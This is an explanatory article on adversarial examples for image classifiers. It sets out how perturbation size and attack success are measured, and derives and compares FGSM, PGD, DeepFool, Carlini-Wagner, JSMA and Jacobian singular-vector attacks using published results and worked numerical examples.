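# Adversarial examples built from a network's sensitivity, compared with FGSM, PGD and other gradient attacks

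## What adversarial examples are and how attacks are scored

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The change is usually too small for a person to notice, yet the network gives the altered picture a different label, often with high confidence. Attackers compute such changes from the network's derivatives. The standard attacks, FGSM and PGD, follow the gradient of the loss for the correct label. Another family uses the derivatives of the network's outputs to look for the input change that moves those outputs most.

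The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, a network trained on the labelled pictures of ImageNet, classified correctly, and computed a small change to each that made AlexNet label it "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. The changes had to be magnified tenfold to be visible in print.

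Whether a change to an image fools a classifier depends on the change's direction, not just its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The digits became hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

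Researchers had fooled linear spam filters as early as 2004 (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*), but in 2013 they were surprised by how small a change could fool a deep network. Szegedy and colleagues suspected that the examples lay in improbable "pockets" of the input space, which random sampling would rarely hit. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that ordinary linear behaviour was enough to cause them. If a unit computes $w^\top x$ and an attacker moves each of $n$ pixels by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the result grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 10,000 pixels, an average weight of 0.1 and a change of 0.01 per pixel, the result grows by 10. This argument led to FGSM. Serban and colleagues cite work by Tanay and Griffin, who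 built linear classifiers that resist such changes, and conclude that linearity is probably only part of the cause.

### The classifier and its derivatives

Write an image as a vector $x$ of $n$ pixel values. The network turns it into $k$ logits $z_1, \dots, z_k$, one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_j(x) = \frac{e^{z_j(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{z_i(x)}}$$

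The network predicts the class with the largest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit. For MNIST, $n$ is 784 (28 by 28 pixels) and $k$ is 10.

The loss measures how badly the network does on a given label $y$. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, $L(x, y) = -\ln p_y(x)$. The loss is 0.01 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, and 4.6 when that probability is 0.01. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker can use the same methods to adjust the image and raise the loss while holding the weights fixed.

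To do this, the attacker needs the input gradient $\nabla_x L(x,y)$, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each of the $n$ pixels gets brighter. A small change $\delta$ to the image raises the loss by roughly $\nabla_x L^\top \delta$. The gradient depends on the label $y$ as well as the image.

The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, $J_{ji} = \partial f_j / \partial x_i$. The outputs $f$ may be the logits or the probabilities, and the two choices give different matrices. On MNIST, $J$ has 7,840 entries, while the gradient has 784. To first order, changing the input by $\delta$ changes the output vector by $J\delta$, so an attacker who has $J$ can predict how a small change will affect each class without needing a label.

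*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) calls the Jacobian the "forward derivative" and illustrates its use on a toy network with two inputs and one output, trained on the logical AND function with inputs rounded to 0 or 1. At the input (1, 0.37) the output was 0.11, which rounds to the correct answer, 0. At (1, 0.43) the correct answer is still 0, but the output was 0.95. Changing the second input by 0.06 moved the output by 0.84, or 14 units of output per unit of input. The derivative spikes sharply between those two points and is small wherever either input is near 0, so an attacker can use it to see in advance which inputs are worth attacking.

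### Three measures of how large a change is

"Small" has no meaning until someone chooses a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. The literature on images mostly uses three. $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ. $L_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. $L_\infty$, also called the max norm, is the largest change to any single pixel. ($L_0$ is a norm only by courtesy, since doubling every change leaves the count where it was.)

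Take a 10-by-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1, and three ways of altering it:

| Change | $L_0$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.1 | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 25 pixels by 0.2 | 25 | 1 | 0.2 |
| One pixel by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The three changes are the same size under $L_2$. An $L_\infty$ limit of 0.1 allows only the one in the top row, which shifts the whole picture faintly. A limit of ten altered pixels allows only the change that flips a single pixel from black to white. An attack designed for one norm can therefore score very poorly under another.

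This makes published figures hard to compare. Szegedy and colleagues report distortion as a root mean square, which is the $L_2$ length divided by $\sqrt{n}$. One of their small MNIST networks failed on every training image at an average distortion of 0.058, which corresponds to an $L_2$ length of about 1.6. Goodfellow and colleagues used an $L_\infty$ limit that allowed each MNIST pixel to move by 0.25. Moving every pixel by that amount gives an $L_2$ length of 7, more than four times as long. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, mistakenly write that FGSM's small step on every pixel in effect minimises Euclidean ($L_2$) distance. Goodfellow and colleagues derived that step as the best one under an $L_\infty$ limit, and moving every pixel by the full amount gives the largest $L_2$ length possible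 within that limit.

### Two ways to score an attack

One way to score an attack is to fix a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest change the attack may make in a stated norm, and count how often the attack succeeds. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM. At $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, a simple softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits and a deeper maxout network misclassified 89.4%. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15%. The CIFAR-10 pixels were preprocessed and had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so that budget is not on the same scale as the MNIST one.

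Papers report such counts in different forms. The fooling rate is the share of inputs whose predicted class the attack changes. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack, so it is also lowered by mistakes the network makes without an attack. For example, Szegedy and colleagues trained a heavily regularised classifier that got 20% of the unaltered MNIST test digits wrong. With a perturbation budget of zero, its robust accuracy is 80% and the fooling rate is zero.

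The other way is to let the attack run until it succeeds and measure how far it had to go. The quantity of interest is the minimal perturbation, the smallest change that alters the prediction:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{class}(x+\delta) \neq \text{class}(x)$$

Nobody can solve this exactly for deep networks in general, because the function is neither linear nor convex. Szegedy and colleagues approximated a version of it with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser. They minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the target class, keeping every pixel between 0 and 1, and searched over the weight. Across six MNIST models, the average distortion that brought accuracy to zero ranged from 0.058 to 0.14. The most heavily regularised linear classifier was the hardest to fool.

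A figure of this kind is an upper bound. A change of that size is enough, but a better attack might find a smaller one. Serban and colleagues cite a comparison by Salman and others in which the upper and lower bounds on robustness differed by as much as five orders of magnitude.

Some results combine the two scores. The attack in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* reached its chosen class 97.10% of the time and altered 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 of the 784 in an MNIST digit. Neither number means much alone, because a looser cap on altered pixels can raise the success rate by allowing larger changes.

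The two scores can also rank a pair of attacks in opposite orders. Suppose attack A needs a change of 0.01 on half the images and 0.09 on the rest, while attack B needs 0.04 on every image. B has the smaller average change, 0.04 against 0.05, but at a budget of 0.02, A fools the network on half the images and B on none. At a budget of 0.05, B fools it on every image and A still on only half. A curve of the fooling rate against the budget would show these differences, most of which an average or a single budget hides. Serban and colleagues describe a proposal by Bastani and colleagues to report two numbers together: the share of inputs that a change within $\epsilon$ can break, and the average size of the smallest such change among those inputs.

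### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker can compute the target network's gradients, which in practice means having its architecture and weights. Papernot and colleagues rank this attacker near the top in capability, followed by one who has only training data similar to the network's, one who can submit inputs and see the outputs, and one who has only some past inputs and outputs.

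An attacker without access to a network's gradients can use those of another network instead. A transfer attack computes the adversarial example on one network, the surrogate, and uses it against another, the target. Szegedy and colleagues found that some of their examples fooled networks that had a different architecture or were trained on a completely separate set of images. White-box and transfer scores measure different things, because an attack can exploit quirks of the surrogate that the target does not share.

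Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds when the network gives any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only when it gives a class chosen beforehand. The ostrich images came from a targeted attack. The original FGSM is untargeted. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) describes the targeted variant, which lowers the loss for the chosen class by stepping against its gradient. Any change that succeeds as a targeted attack also succeeds as an untargeted one, so the smallest untargeted change is never larger than the smallest targeted one. A table that compares the two kinds of attack therefore puts the targeted one at a disadvantage.

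### Two meanings of "sensitivity"

The word "sensitivity" causes a lot of confusion in this literature. Serban and colleagues use "sensitivity analysis" for any method that works out how much each input feature contributes to the result and then perturbs the features that matter. They include FGSM, PGD, JSMA (the saliency-map attack from the *Limitations* paper) and an attack built on singular vectors of Jacobian matrices. Papernot and colleagues had earlier, in the distillation paper, divided the construction of an adversarial example into "direction sensitivity estimation" and "perturbation selection", and counted both the loss gradient and the Jacobian as ways to do the first step. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) adopts this division and also places FGSM under sensitivity estimation.

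This usage gives one name to two kinds of attack that can choose different changes to an input, though it isn't wrong, since the gradient of the loss does measure the loss's sensitivity. *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization* (2022) makes a more useful distinction, calling FGSM and PGD "gradient-based" attacks and JSMA a "Jacobian-based" attack.

In the narrower sense, sensitivity is how much a network's output changes per unit of change in its input, near a given input. The Lipschitz constant bounds this sensitivity over the whole input space. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines it as a number $K$ with $\|f(u)-f(v)\| \le K\|u-v\|$ for all pairs of inputs. An attacker, however, is concerned only with the neighbourhood of one image. A loss-gradient attack changes the input to raise the loss for the correct label, while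 an output-sensitivity attack uses the derivatives of the outputs to find the change that moves them most, either all together or in chosen classes. JSMA targets chosen classes by selecting pixels that raise the target class's probability and lower the others. Attacks on all the outputs use the Jacobian's leading singular vector, which is the input direction that the matrix stretches most, or the Fisher information matrix, which measures how far the predicted probabilities move.

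A made-up case with three classes shows how the two aims can part company, and how both can miss. A network looks at a picture of a cat and gives cat, dog and fox probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, for a loss of 0.51. Three changes to the picture would have these effects:

| New probabilities (cat, dog, fox) | Loss for "cat" | Distance the probabilities moved ($L_2$) | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
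| 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.28 | cat |
| 0.42, 0.29, 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.26 | cat |
| 0.44, 0.46, 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.23 | dog |

An attacker maximizing movement in the outputs would pick the top row, which only shifts probability between two wrong classes and leaves the loss unchanged. An attacker maximizing the loss would pick the middle row, where the network still predicts cat. Only the change in the bottom row fools the network, and it ranks second on loss and last on movement.

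## How FGSM and PGD follow the gradient of the loss

With only three candidate changes to a cat picture, an attacker can compute the loss for each and pick the highest. A real image allows far too many candidates for that, so loss-gradient attacks replace the loss near the image with a linear approximation, whose maximum has a formula:

$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x,y) + g^\top \delta, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(x,y)$$

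The attacker cannot change $L(x,y)$, so the attack maximizes $g^\top\delta$ within the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. The best $\delta$ depends on the norm that defines the budget.

### One step within the budget

An $L_\infty$ budget lets every pixel move by up to $\epsilon$, whatever the others do. The product $g^\top\delta$ is a sum with one term per pixel, $g_i\delta_i$, and each term is largest when its pixel moves the full distance in the direction that raises the loss:

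$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. It raises the approximated loss by $\epsilon\|g\|_1$, where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Computing the gradient takes one pass of backpropagation, which is also used to compute gradients during training.

Under an $L_2$ budget the pixels have to share. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $g^\top\delta$ is at most $\|g\|_2\|\delta\|_2$, and it reaches that value only when $\delta$ points along the gradient:

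$$\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

This is the fast gradient method (FGM), which the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists as "Fast Gradient $L_2$". Each pixel now moves in proportion to its slope. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015) gives both formulas and adds one for $L_1$, the sum of the absolute changes. Under $L_1$, the attacker changes only the pixel with the steepest slope, by the full amount allowed. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) uses Hölder's inequality to prove a general rule for $p$-norms that covers all three cases.

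Take an image of three pixels with the gradient (0.6, −0.3, 0.1):

| Step | Change to the pixels | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 0.100, −0.100, 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.173 | 0.100 |
| FGM with the same $L_2$ length | 0.153, −0.077, 0.026 | 0.153 | 0.173 | 0.117 |
| Gradient scaled to $L_\infty = 0.1$ | 0.100, −0.050, 0.017 | 0.100 | 0.113 | 0.077 |

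FGM raises the loss more than FGSM for the same Euclidean length, but it exceeds the $L_\infty$ limit of 0.1. FGSM ignores the size of each slope, so it moves the pixel with slope 0.1 as far as the one with slope 0.6. The survey calls the step in the bottom row "Fast Gradient $L_\infty$", an unfortunate name because the step raises the loss less than FGSM does under an $L_\infty$ budget.

### Why tiny changes add up

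In the earlier example of 10,000 pixels, the output grew so much because every pixel pushed it the same way. If all the weights are equal in size and the attacker picks each pixel's direction by tossing a coin, most of the contributions cancel, and the output typically changes by $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$ instead of $\epsilon m n$, or 0.1 instead of 10. Random noise would have to move each pixel by 1, the whole range from black to white, to typically change the output by 10. This is why the digits that Szegedy and colleagues covered in heavy noise were so much easier to classify than digits with a faint adversarial change.

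For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the perturbation within its $L_\infty$ budget that increases the loss most. Logistic regression classifies by the sign of a score $w^\top x + b$, and its loss depends only on how far the score lies on the correct side of zero. A perturbation within a budget of $\epsilon$ can move the score by at most $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, and FGSM moves it by exactly that much. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% after FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$. To a human observer, the pattern that FGSM added did not look related to 3s and 7s.

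They expected deep networks to be vulnerable to the same attack because designers keep networks close to linear to make them easy to train. Their best-known figure, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reprints, supports this expectation. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and after an FGSM step of 0.007 it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

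The formula $\epsilon m n$ implies that vulnerability grows in proportion to the number of pixels, but only if the average weight stays the same as images get larger. Standard initialisation gives a unit smaller weights when it has more inputs. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that in many standard architectures, before training, $\|g\|_1$, which is what FGSM gains per unit of budget, grows only as the square root of the number of inputs. Going from an MNIST digit with 784 values to a colour image with 268,203 (299 by 299 pixels in three colours), proportional growth would be a factor of 342. Square-root growth would be a factor of 18.5, which is still large.

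*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) raises a more direct objection. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the input space into regions and their output is exactly linear inside each one. The paper found that the line from an image to its FGSM example crosses many such regions, and more of them than lines in random directions do. It concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. The result does rule out a single linear function describing the network over the whole step, but the output can still be close to linear across many regions if its slope changes little between them. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) followed the target class's logit along the line from an image to an adversarial example, for 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They found it mostly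 linear, with a correlation above 0.9. However, they used adversarial examples from their own attack, not from FGSM, and a correlation of 0.9 still allows considerable curvature. The linear account seems to be right as an approximation, and a single step works better when that approximation is more accurate.

### Repeating the step: BIM and PGD

Curvature makes a single step less effective because the best direction for one pixel can depend on how far another has moved. Suppose two pixels change by $a$ and $b$, measured in units of the budget so that each lies between −1 and 1, and the loss rises by $a + 0.2b - ab$. At the original image the slopes are 1 and 0.2, so FGSM sets both changes to 1. The linear approximation predicts a rise of 1.2, but the true rise is 0.2. Once $a$ passes 0.2, raising $b$ lowers the loss, but FGSM doesn't account for this because it computes the gradient only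 at the original image.

Now the attacker takes steps of 0.25 and recomputes the gradient after each one. The first step leads to (0.25, 0.25), where the slope for $b$ has become −0.05, so the attacker starts decreasing $b$. After six steps in total, the attacker reaches (1, −1), where the loss has risen by 1.8, the largest increase possible within the budget.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this as the basic iterative method (BIM):

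$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right\}$$

Clipping keeps every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value and inside the valid range from 0 to 255. "Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" used a step size $\alpha$ of 1 and set the number of steps to the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\epsilon$, which gives 10 steps for $\epsilon = 8$ and 20 for $\epsilon = 16$. The paper also tested a targeted version, aimed at the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

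Many papers call BIM "I-FGSM", sometimes with a different step size. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) defines I-FGSM with a step of $\epsilon/T$ for $T$ steps, so that the attack cannot leave the budget and needs no clipping. A pixel that starts in the wrong direction then cannot reach the far edge. In the two-pixel example, four steps of 0.25 end at (1, −0.5), with a rise of 1.4 instead of 1.8. (A variant from *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), which accumulates the gradients of past steps, matters mostly for transfer attacks.)

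Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, adds a random start:

1. Pick a random point within the budget around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Take a step of size $\alpha$, along the sign of the gradient for an $L_\infty$ budget or along the normalised gradient for an $L_2$ budget.
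4. Project back into the budget. For $L_\infty$, clip each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. For $L_2$, shrink the whole change to length $\epsilon$ if it has grown longer. Then clip the pixels to the valid range.
5. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

An attacker can also run PGD from several random starts and keep the best result. PGD is called "descent" although it climbs the loss, because Mądry and colleagues describe it as descent on the negative of the loss. They used a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, and a budget of 8 (out of 255) and 7 steps of 2 on CIFAR-10. Both sets of steps add up to more than the budget, so a pixel can change direction at least once and still reach the limit.

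### What the extra steps gained

Mądry and colleagues compared the attacks on CIFAR-10 at the same budget of 8. These are the accuracies of the smaller of their two architectures on the 10,000 test images:

| Training | No attack | FGSM | FGSM after a small random change | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| FGSM examples | 87.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
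| PGD examples | 79.4% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 47.1% | 43.7% |

On the ordinary network, FGSM left more than a quarter of the images correctly classified, while PGD left almost none. Both attacks had the same perturbation budget, so the difference is due entirely to PGD's better search. PGD makes most of this gain within seven steps.

The network trained on FGSM examples shows that FGSM alone is not a reliable test of robustness. Its accuracy was higher on FGSM examples than on clean images, but PGD reduced it to zero. Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces a very restricted set of examples, to which the network overfits. They add that for small perturbation budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD, which would mean that the failure depends on the size of the budget.

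Kurakin and colleagues had found FGSM's limits a year earlier on ImageNet. They attacked Inception v3 on all 50,000 validation images with budgets from 2 to 128. FGSM halved the accuracy at the smallest budgets, but increasing the budget to about 32 reduced it little further. Above that, accuracy fell towards zero, but the noise also destroyed the picture for human viewers. BIM made better adversarial images than FGSM at budgets below 48 and stopped improving above that.

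The random start lets PGD reach examples that FGSM cannot. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many starting points around the same image, it ended at many separate local maxima of the loss. The perturbations were about as far apart as random points within the budget and at angles close to 90° to each other. Some had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, whereas FGSM's perturbation always has a positive one. The maxima had very similar losses, even across 100,000 starts for a single image, and they conjectured that no other attack using only loss gradients would do much better than PGD.

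*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* conjectures that PGD is about as strong as any attack that uses only first-order gradient information. Its results show that the number of steps and starts still affects the measured accuracy of a robust network. A PGD-trained MNIST network kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps from one start, and 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starts. Suites such as AutoAttack later tested the conjecture more rigorously.

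### Two attacks that look for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD try to increase the loss within a fixed limit on the perturbation's size. An attacker who wants the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction can use the same linear approximation to estimate the size needed to close the gap between the network's output for the predicted class and its output for a rival class. If the gap is $m$ and its gradient is $\nabla m$, the smallest $L_2$ change that closes it has length of about $m/\|\nabla m\|_2$. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) extends this to other norms. For $L_\infty$, the attacker divides $m$ by $\|\nabla m\|_1$ and changes every pixel by the same amount, as in FGSM.

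DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, applies this estimate repeatedly. At the current point $x$ it computes an approximate distance to the boundary with each rival class $k$,

$$d_k = \frac{|f_k(x) - f_{c}(x)|}{\|\nabla f_k(x) - \nabla f_{c}(x)\|_2}$$

where $c$ is the class the network predicted for the original image. A rival with a gap of 3 and a gradient of length 3 is closer than one with a gap of 2 and a gradient of length 1. DeepFool steps straight towards the nearest boundary, recomputes everything there, and stops when the prediction changes. It then lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure of crossing. Neither the loss nor the correct label enters the calculation. DeepFool works with rows of the Jacobian, as output-sensitivity attacks do, though it aims for the nearest boundary and not for the largest movement of the outputs.

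In 2015, DeepFool's average change on GoogLeNet was 0.19% of the image's $L_2$ length, against 4.7% for FGSM. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, FGSM's changes were roughly 3.5 to 5 times as long as DeepFool's. This comparison puts FGSM at a disadvantage. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a single $\epsilon$ for each network, large enough to fool it on 90% of the images, so the easier images got a bigger change than they needed. They also measured the changes in $L_2$, which FGSM was not designed for. The L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues, which does minimise an $L_2$ change, made changes only 4% to 30% larger than DeepFool's, but it took seconds per image, while DeepFool took about a second or less.

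Carlini and Wagner spent far more computation to get smaller changes. For a target class $t$, their $L_2$ attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\left(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\right)$$

The second term is a margin, the amount by which the target's logit falls below the highest other logit. With $\kappa = 0$, this term becomes zero once the target's logit is the highest, and the attack then minimises only the size of the change. With a larger $\kappa$, the attack continues until the target's logit exceeds the others by at least $\kappa$. To keep the pixels between 0 and 1, the attack expresses the altered image as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$ and optimises over $w$, which can take any value. A binary search finds a small $c$ for which the attack still succeeds. The original tests used 20 values of $c$ with 10,000 optimisation steps each, or 200,000 steps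 per image, compared with one for FGSM.

Replacing the cross-entropy loss with the logit margin reduced the average $L_2$ change on MNIST with random targets from 4.35 to 3.47, and the attack always succeeded with either objective. The finished Carlini-Wagner attack also found smaller changes than DeepFool: 1.36 against 2.11 on MNIST, 0.17 against 0.85 on CIFAR-10, and 0.32 against 0.91 on ImageNet. Because DeepFool is untargeted, this comparison uses the easiest target class for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

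Carlini and Wagner also built an $L_\infty$ attack, but its advantage over repeated gradient steps was small. With random targets and no limit on the size of the change, FGSM reached the target on 42% of MNIST images, 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images. Iterative FGSM reached it on at least 99% of images in all three datasets, and the Carlini-Wagner attack on 100%. The average change on MNIST was 0.19 for iterative FGSM and 0.16 for the Carlini-Wagner attack, and on CIFAR-10 it was 0.014 and 0.013. With the easiest target on CIFAR-10, however, Carlini and Wagner's table lists a smaller change for iterative FGSM (0.0078) than for their attack (0.0092), which contradicts their statement that their attacks find closer examples for every norm and dataset.

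The Carlini-Wagner attack became famous for breaking Papernot and colleagues' defensive distillation within a year (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). Distillation had made the logits so large that the gradient of the loss usually rounded to zero, which stopped attacks that relied on it. The Carlini-Wagner attack used the gradient of the logit margin, which was still usable, and succeeded on every image.

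In later tables, "CW" often refers to a variant of the original attack, such as the one Mądry and colleagues used, which keeps only the margin term and optimises it with PGD inside a fixed $L_\infty$ budget. Their larger PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had 46.8% accuracy against 30 steps of this attack and 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD on the ordinary loss.

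## How to find the input changes that move the output most

The loss is a single number, so FGSM and PGD need only one gradient per step. A change to the image can raise some class outputs and lower others, so an attacker who wants to move the outputs most must first choose how to measure the change. JSMA measures how far one class's output rises while the others fall. Singular-vector attacks measure the length of the change in the output vector, and the Fisher attack measures the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities.

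### JSMA: scoring pixels for a target class

Papernot and colleagues designed JSMA for an attacker who wants a particular class $t$ and wants to alter as few pixels as possible, which makes it an $L_0$ attack. It starts from two rates for each pixel $i$:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\partial f_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta_i = \sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is how fast the target's output rises as pixel $i$ gets brighter, and $\beta_i$ is the sum of these rates for all the other outputs. A useful pixel has a positive $\alpha_i$ and a negative $\beta_i$. JSMA gives such a pixel the score $\alpha_i|\beta_i|$ and every other pixel a score of zero. Together, the scores form the saliency map.

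Few pixels pass both tests on their own, so JSMA scores them in pairs. In an example from the paper, one pixel has $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, and another has $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = -6$. The first fails because it slightly raises the other classes, and the second fails because it slightly lowers the target. Together they have $\alpha = 4.5$ and $\beta = -5.9$, so the pair passes both tests, with a score of 26.6.

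The attack then runs as follows:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Add up $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for every pair of available pixels, and find the pair with the highest score.
3. Set both pixels to full brightness and remove them from the search.
4. Stop if the network now predicts the target class, if the number of altered pixels has reached its cap, or if no pixels remain. Otherwise return to step 1.

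The search is greedy and never restores a pixel. Papernot and colleagues capped the changes at 14.5% of an MNIST digit's 784 pixels, which allows 56 rounds of two pixels each. Higher caps barely raised the success rate. Larger changes also made the digits harder for people to read. Online participants classified 90% of the digits correctly when at most 14.29% of the pixels had changed, and 71% when more had changed.

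To check the saliency map, Papernot and colleagues ran the attack on a blank image, once for each digit. The pixels it switched on formed a recognisable 0, 2, 3 and 5, but the patterns for the other six digits were less clear. A reverse version of the attack, which darkens pixels and selects those for which $\alpha$ is negative and $\beta$ is positive, succeeded less often.

The search over pairs takes more computation as images grow. An MNIST digit has 306,936 pairs of pixels, which a computer can score in well under a second. A colour image with 268,203 values has about 36 billion pairs, and the attack must rescore them in every round.

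Papernot and colleagues took the derivatives at the ten units just before softmax, because softmax makes the derivatives extreme. Probabilities always add up to 1, so if $f$ is the vector of probabilities, the other classes together lose whatever the target gains, and $\beta_i = -\alpha_i$ for every pixel. The score becomes $\alpha_i^2$, the two tests become equivalent, and the best pair is the two pixels that raise the target's probability fastest. The saliency map's second term and the pairing therefore make a difference only when $f$ is the vector of logits.

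Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, treat the version of JSMA that uses probabilities as the original and credit the version that uses logits to Carlini and Wagner. The probability version did better in Wiyatno and Xu's tests. On one MNIST network, it changed 18 pixels on average, compared with 52 for the logit version. So "JSMA" in a results table can refer to either of two attacks that choose different pixels.

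Wiyatno and Xu also modified JSMA so that the attacker doesn't have to choose a target class or decide whether to brighten or darken pixels. Their non-targeted version selects pixels that lower the output for the correct class and raise the outputs for the rest, and it stops at any wrong prediction. Their "maximal" version tests every class in every round, with both brightening and darkening, and changes the pixel pair with the highest saliency score. It records past changes to avoid undoing them.

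### Singular vectors of the Jacobian

JSMA changes two pixels at a time and looks at one target class. An attacker can instead change all the pixels at once and ask for the largest movement in all the outputs together. The problem is then to find the direction that $J$ stretches most. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, write it as

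$$\max_v \|Jv\|_q \quad \text{such that} \quad \|v\|_p = 1$$

and call the solution the $(p,q)$-singular vector. The attacker multiplies it by $\epsilon$ and adds it to the image. The norm $p$ is the one that defines the perturbation budget, and $q$ defines how to measure the movement of the outputs. With $p = q = 2$, the solution is the ordinary leading singular vector.

Take a network with two pixels and two outputs, whose Jacobian is

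$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

We measure the outputs with $q = 2$. Under an $L_2$ budget, the best direction is (0.88, 0.47), which $J$ stretches by a factor of 3.26. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, the best choice is (1, 1), which moves the outputs by (4, 2), a distance of 4.47. The $L_\infty$ problem always has a solution with every pixel at its limit, as in FGSM, because a convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner. Finding the right corner is hard because an image with $n$ pixels has $2^n$ of them.

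Khrulkov and Oseledets use a generalised power method, which goes back to work by Boyd in 1974. It repeats the update

$$v \leftarrow \psi_{p'}\!\left(J^\top \psi_q(Jv)\right), \qquad \psi_r(u) = \mathrm{sign}(u)\,|u|^{r-1}$$

and rescales $v$ to length 1 in the $p$-norm each time. The function $\psi_r$ acts on each entry separately, and $p'$ is the number for which $1/p + 1/p' = 1$.

In the update, $J^\top\psi_q(Jv)$ is the gradient of $\|Jv\|_q^q/q$, so moving $v$ in that direction increases the output movement. The outer $\psi_{p'}$ then gives the vector within the budget that has the largest inner product with that gradient. For $p = 2$ it leaves the gradient as it is, and for $p = \infty$ it takes the sign of each entry. FGM and FGSM, respectively, apply these same rules to the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of the output movement. When $p = q = 2$, the procedure is ordinary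 power iteration on $J^\top J$.

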